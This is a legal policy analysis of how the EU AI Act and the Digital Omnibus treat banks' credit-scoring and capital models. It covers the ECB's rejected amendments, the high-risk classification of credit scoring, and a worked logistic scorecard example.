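Those requirements matter most to a bank because an overlap does not by itself reduce its legal obligations. If a banking rule on data quality closely resembles Article 10 of the AI Act, the bank may be able to use the same evidence for both, but it must still show that it complies with each.

The EBA's letter came two days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, so it could have influenced only the later negotiations. There is no sign that it led to wider exceptions. The European Union left all six provisions in the first table unchanged.

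The Digital Omnibus provides for more guidance, though little of it is specific to banks. The Commission's guidelines must now cover deployers' duties under Article 26, including the monitoring duty that banks can meet by following banking rules. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and EU product law. These will cover Article 17(3), which lets companies use quality management systems they already have under other EU laws, but they need not cover Article 17(4), the corresponding provision for financial institutions.

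### When a capital model also helps to decide who gets a loan

By 2026 the ECB had identified a conflict it had not raised in 2021. Some banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. Like credit-scoring models, these models may estimate how likely each borrower is to default.

The ECB notes that, under recital 58 of the AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but AI systems that EU law provides for to calculate capital requirements should not. However, under Article 144(1)(b) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU law on how much capital banks need, internal models should play an essential role in approving credit. This rule discourages a bank from using one set of estimates to keep its capital requirement low and another to decide whom to lend to, and it also ties the capital model closely to the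 scoring model.

A market surveillance authority might tell a bank to remove a variable from its scoring model because it disadvantages one group of applicants. If the bank's capital model uses the same variable, the bank may have to change that model too, or explain to its prudential supervisor why its lending decisions no longer follow its capital estimates. The supervisor might object that removing the variable makes the loss estimates less accurate, and both authorities could be right under their own laws.

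None of the ECB's amendments would have fully resolved this conflict. The ECB proposed excluding simple regression models from the high-risk category, which would have removed the conflict for those models but not for more complex ones. The Digital Omnibus does not address the conflict.

Recital 58 may also give banks less protection than it seems to. If a bank uses one system both to calculate capital and to score applicants, the recital covers the first use, but Annex III still lists the second as high-risk.

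### What the ECB asked for in 2026

Three of the ECB's five amendments of 2026 concerned the relationship between the Act and banking rules. Lawmakers adopted none of them.

The ECB proposed amendment 1, the clause protecting banking supervisors' powers, in response to the same mechanism it had welcomed in 2021. The clause's omission may leave banks unsure of the ECB's role, but it takes no powers away because the ECB's mandate does not depend on the clause.

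Amendment 2 concerned harmonised standards, the technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the Act. The ECB wanted a new Article 40(4) stating that using them is voluntary and does not affect its supervisory tasks. The Digital Omnibus instead adds a passage to Article 40(2) on standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act together with the product laws in Annex I, which do not include banking law.

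Harmonised standards are already voluntary under general EU law, so part of the amendment would have changed nothing. Banks still had a particular reason to want it, because Article 17(4) requires a bank that relies on its governance rules to take the standards into account. A market surveillance authority could therefore ask why the bank departed from them, even if its prudential supervisor was satisfied with its governance.

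In amendment 4, the ECB proposed letting the EBA and its counterparts for securities markets and insurance "provide input" to guidelines on applying the Act to financial firms. It argued that these authorities are well placed to find overlaps and inconsistencies with financial law. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which member states are represented, but does not mention the financial authorities.

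This refusal probably has the least practical effect of the three. The Commission can consult the EBA without a special clause, and the EBA had already sent the Commission the comparison of November 2025. Under Article 70(8), national AI authorities are to consult, as appropriate, the authorities responsible for other EU laws before giving guidance in areas those laws cover. But the financial authorities have no guaranteed role in drafting the Commission's guidelines.

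## Deciding whether a credit-scoring model is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties for a bank's scoring system apply only if the system is high-risk under Annex III, point 5(b). The Commission's 2021 wording made an exception only for small providers' own systems. The ECB objected that this wording would cover routine tools, because the proposal's definition of AI included ordinary statistical methods. Its examples were models for choosing which customers to approach, models for collecting debts, and standard scorecards.

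The ECB made three requests:

- **Exempt simple models.** A system would not be high-risk if it relied on the "standalone use" of linear regression, logistic regression or decision trees, if people supervised it, and if its impact on the assessment of creditworthiness was "minor" (amendment 7).
- **Delay the duties.** Credit-scoring systems would become high-risk only after the Commission had adopted common specifications for them (also amendment 7). The specifications would explain how such a system could count as compliant and when the exception for small providers applied.
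- **Consult banking authorities.** The Commission would have to ask for their views before adopting specifications that affect banks (amendment 4).

Regression multiplies each fact about an applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of questions, such as whether they have missed a payment.

### One scorecard under four versions of the rule

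Suppose a bank uses a small logistic scorecard to decide on mortgage applications. It has estimated the weights from its past loans:

z = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.02 × months in current job

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 10%. For an applicant with two missed payments and 24 months in the job, z is −3 + 1.6 − 0.48 = −1.88, which gives a probability of about 13%, so the bank refuses the application. With no missed payments, z would be −3.48 and the probability about 3%, and the bank would lend.

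The weights are easy to interpret. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, and each extra month in the job lowers them by about 2%. The refused applicant would have needed 40 months in the job to get below the limit.

| Version of point 5(b) | Is the scorecard high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Yes, unless the bank is a small provider | The definition of AI includes statistical methods |
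| ECB's text, 2021 | Probably, once common specifications exist | The score decides the outcome, so its impact is hard to call minor |
| AI Act, 2024 | Yes, if the scorecard is an AI system | No technique is exempt |
| ECB's text, 2026 | No, if people supervise it | It relies solely on logistic regression |

### Can a score that decides a refusal be "minor"?

The ECB did not define "minor". Its wording concerns the technique's impact on the assessment of creditworthiness, not on the applicant. A score might have a minor impact on the assessment if a loan officer studies the whole file and treats the score as one item among many, or if the bank uses it only to decide which applications to handle first.

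In the example, the assessment consists only of the score, and an applicant refused with two missed payments would have received the loan with none. It is hard to consider that impact minor, either on the assessment or on the applicant.

The Court of Justice took a similar approach under data protection law in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

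The 2021 exemption would therefore have failed to cover much of what it was meant to cover. The ECB gave the logistic scorecard as an example of a model that should not face the full requirements, but a bank that relies on such a scorecard to accept or refuse people would probably not have met the ECB's condition for the exemption.

### What lawmakers changed

Parliament and Council kept credit scoring in Annex III and exempted no technique. They made two other changes to point 5(b), both of which Parliament had proposed in June 2023:

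- They removed the exception for small providers, so a small lender's scorecard is now covered too. The ECB had wanted the Commission to define this exception, and had not asked for its removal.
- They added an exception for AI systems used to detect financial fraud, which the ECB had not requested either. A tool that looks for forged payslips could benefit from it. The scorecard could not, because it predicts whether an applicant will repay.

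The final AI Act does not include the consultation the ECB requested. Article 41 requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum when it drafts common specifications. The forum's members come from industry, civil society and academia, among others. The article does not mention banking authorities, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend it.

The ECB also pointed out that credit scoring was the only use specific to banks on the Commission's high-risk list. It mentioned other systems that banks were using or considering: models that link sales and transaction data to detect misconduct, real-time payment monitoring, and customer profiling to detect money laundering. It offered to help the Commission identify further risks but did not ask lawmakers to add any of these systems to the list.

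Lawmakers extended the list of high-risk financial uses to life and health insurance, where point 5(c) now covers risk assessment and pricing. The list still does not include anti-money-laundering systems as a banking use.

### Why the general exception does not help

Article 6(3), which the Commission's proposal did not contain, lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

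- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exception is never available to a listed system that profiles people, even if a bank argues that the system only prepares the loan officer's decision. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, which defines it as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A bank's scorecard fits this definition closely because it uses a person's missed payments and job history to predict whether that person will default.

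Almost any system that scores individuals from their personal data, however simple, will not qualify for the exemption because it profiles them. A tool that only checks whether an application form is complete could still qualify, because it does not evaluate the applicant. The profiling rule applies only to systems that Annex III already lists, so it does not make a bank's anti-money-laundering system high-risk.

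### Is logistic regression AI at all?

The scorecard would also fall outside point 5(b) if it were not an AI system. The final Act replaces the proposal's list of techniques with a general definition, under which an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

The bank estimated the scorecard's weights from past loans, each labelled as repaid or defaulted. This matches how the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describes supervised learning, one of the recognised AI techniques. If the bank's staff had instead chosen the weights from experience, the scorecard would arguably fall outside the definition of an AI system.

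Paragraph 42 of those guidelines appears to point the other way. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Commentators disagree about what this means:

- Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression.
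- The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reads the paragraph narrowly. According to ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, regression is excluded only in the context of mathematical optimisation and is otherwise within the Act.
- The law-firm blog post Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) is more cautious. It welcomes the suggestion that regression "could" fall outside the definition, but finds no obvious logic in the Commission's examples.

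The narrow reading fits the sentence better. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a telecommunications program that allocates bandwidth, which is very different from predicting whether a person will repay a loan.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, some systems that infer only narrowly can fall outside the definition of AI because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This could help banks, since a scorecard with two fixed weights might fit that description. But under the same guidelines a system can be AI even if it learns nothing after deployment, so having fixed weights is not enough to exclude a scorecard.

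A bank would take a risk by relying on paragraph 42. The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 29 July 2025, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The ECB evidently did not consider the matter settled, because in March 2026 it named paragraph 42 as a place where the Commission could clarify the status of regression under the Act.

### Purpose matters more than technique

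Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" of whether Annex III covers an AI system is whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. This leaves little room for an exemption based on technique. A logistic regression and a neural network that score the same mortgage applicants therefore belong in the same category, provided both are AI systems.

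The Commission also says that human supervision cannot change the classification. It treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, so a provider cannot avoid that status by requiring a person to be involved. In both of its opinions, the ECB made human supervision a condition of the exemption it proposed.

A bank also cannot avoid a high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as one system. For example, it would not assess a regression separately from a more complex model that supplies its inputs.

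The draft is more generous about who the borrower is and what the credit is for:

- A system that assesses only companies is outside point 5(b).
- So is the assessment of a company's owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.
- Sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that scores their business using only business data does not evaluate a natural person.
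- The credit check must concern an essential service. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, mortgages and bank accounts qualify, while premium credit cards do not.

The example scorecard would be high-risk for mortgages but might not be for a premium credit card, even if the weights were identical. The draft also has a section on how point 5(b) relates to the rule linking capital models to lending decisions. The ECB had raised the conflict between them two months earlier.

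The Commission released the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, although they were due on 2 February, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, gives 23 July as the extended deadline for comments and the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. The guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

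### The ECB's second attempt

In 2026 the ECB asked for an exemption that was broader in one respect and narrower in another. Its amendment 5 would have exempted scoring systems that "rely solely on linear or logistic regressions under human supervision". It dropped the condition that the impact be minor, so it would have covered the example scorecard even though that scorecard is used to decide who gets a mortgage.

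The proposed wording also dropped decision trees, but the ECB's explanation below it still mentions them. The ECB gave no reason for the difference, which may be a drafting error.

The opinion and the amendment also differ on regression. In the opinion, the ECB argues for excluding "generalised linear models", a family that includes linear, logistic and probit regression. The exclusion in its proposed amendment would not cover a probit scorecard, although probit differs from logistic regression mainly in the curve that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. A probit scorecard would rank most applicants in nearly the same way as a logistic one.

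### Should simple models be exempt?

The ECB's best argument is transparency, since anyone with the formula can work out why the bank refused the applicant in the example and what would have changed the result. The ECB cited work published by the National Bank of Belgium, the Financial Stability Institute and the Bank of Spain on how far people can interpret and explain such models. It reasoned that the Act's stricter requirements are mainly meant for complex or self-learning systems that work as "black boxes".

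The ECB also argued that banks have long used regression and that their supervisors already examine it. The ECB itself exempts regression models from the stricter expectations it applies to complex models used for capital requirements. It thought full high-risk duties would add costs without materially reducing risk.

Even a transparent credit-scoring model may need regulating, because it can do both kinds of harm that lawmakers cite in recital 58 to justify the high-risk label. It can limit people's access to money, housing and other essential services, and it can repeat historical discrimination.

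Under the scorecard, the bank refuses an applicant who has missed two payments and spent 24 months in their job, but accepts one who has missed two payments and spent 40 months in theirs. If women in the bank's market more often have short job histories because they have taken time off to care for children, the model will put them at a disadvantage even though it contains no information about sex. The weight of −0.02 on job length is visible, but it does not reveal this effect. To find it, the bank has to compare results between groups, which the Act's rules on data and bias are meant to make it do.

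Existing supervision is a weak substitute for the AI Act's high-risk rules because prudential supervisors are not responsible for protecting individuals, as the ECB stressed in 2021. A prudential supervisor may be satisfied with a scorecard that predicts losses accurately even if it treats some groups unfairly.

The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the "technology-neutral approach" that the ECB cited to support it in 2021. The ECB described its guiding principle as "same activity, same risks, same supervision". Under its amendment, two banks could score the same people for the same loans and face different duties because one used regression and the other a different method. To argue that the risks differ, the ECB would have to show that regression carries less risk of discrimination as well as being easier to explain. It did not do so in either opinion, and in 2026 it no longer used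 the phrase.

An exemption could also discourage banks from replacing a scorecard with a more accurate or fairer model, because the replacement would be subject to the full duties.

On balance, the case for lighter compliance is stronger than the case for exemption. The ECB suggested a way to do this in 2021, when it wrote that some scoring practices are simple and standardised enough for common specifications to set out how they can comply. A bank with a two-variable scorecard could then meet the requirements cheaply but would still have to check its data and the scorecard's effects on applicants.

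Lawmakers did not adopt the exemption. The European Parliament and Council did not amend Annex III in the Digital Omnibus, so the wording of point 5(b) has not changed since 2024. The Commission can still change the annex through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, if the conditions in Article 7 are met.

### From a conditional delay to a fixed date

The ECB's 2021 opinion would have postponed high-risk status for credit scoring until the Commission adopted common specifications, with no final date. The Commission was allowed but not obliged to adopt them, so the duties attached to high-risk status might never have begun. Parliament and Council instead chose a fixed date, 2 August 2026, for all the uses in Annex III.

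By late 2025 the technical standards were behind schedule, and the European Commission proposed something closer to the ECB's idea. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would start the duties for Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines, and no later than 2 December 2027. Unlike the ECB's version, this plan covered every use in Annex III, did not depend on common specifications alone, and had a deadline.

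The European Parliament and Council kept the deadline but dropped the mechanism, so the main duties begin on that date even if the support isn't ready. In recital 40, they blame the delay on late standards, specifications and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

Banks got more time for much the same reason the ECB had given in 2021, but there is no sign that the ECB caused the delay. The Commission based its proposal on consultations with companies and other stakeholders, and the ECB did not ask for a postponement in its 2026 opinion.

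The new date may help banks with old scorecards, because the Act covers systems already in service only once their design changes significantly. A bank that does not change its scorecard could keep using it without meeting the high-risk rules. Updating the weights with recent data might not count as a significant change, but adding variables or replacing the regression with another kind of model would be more likely to count.
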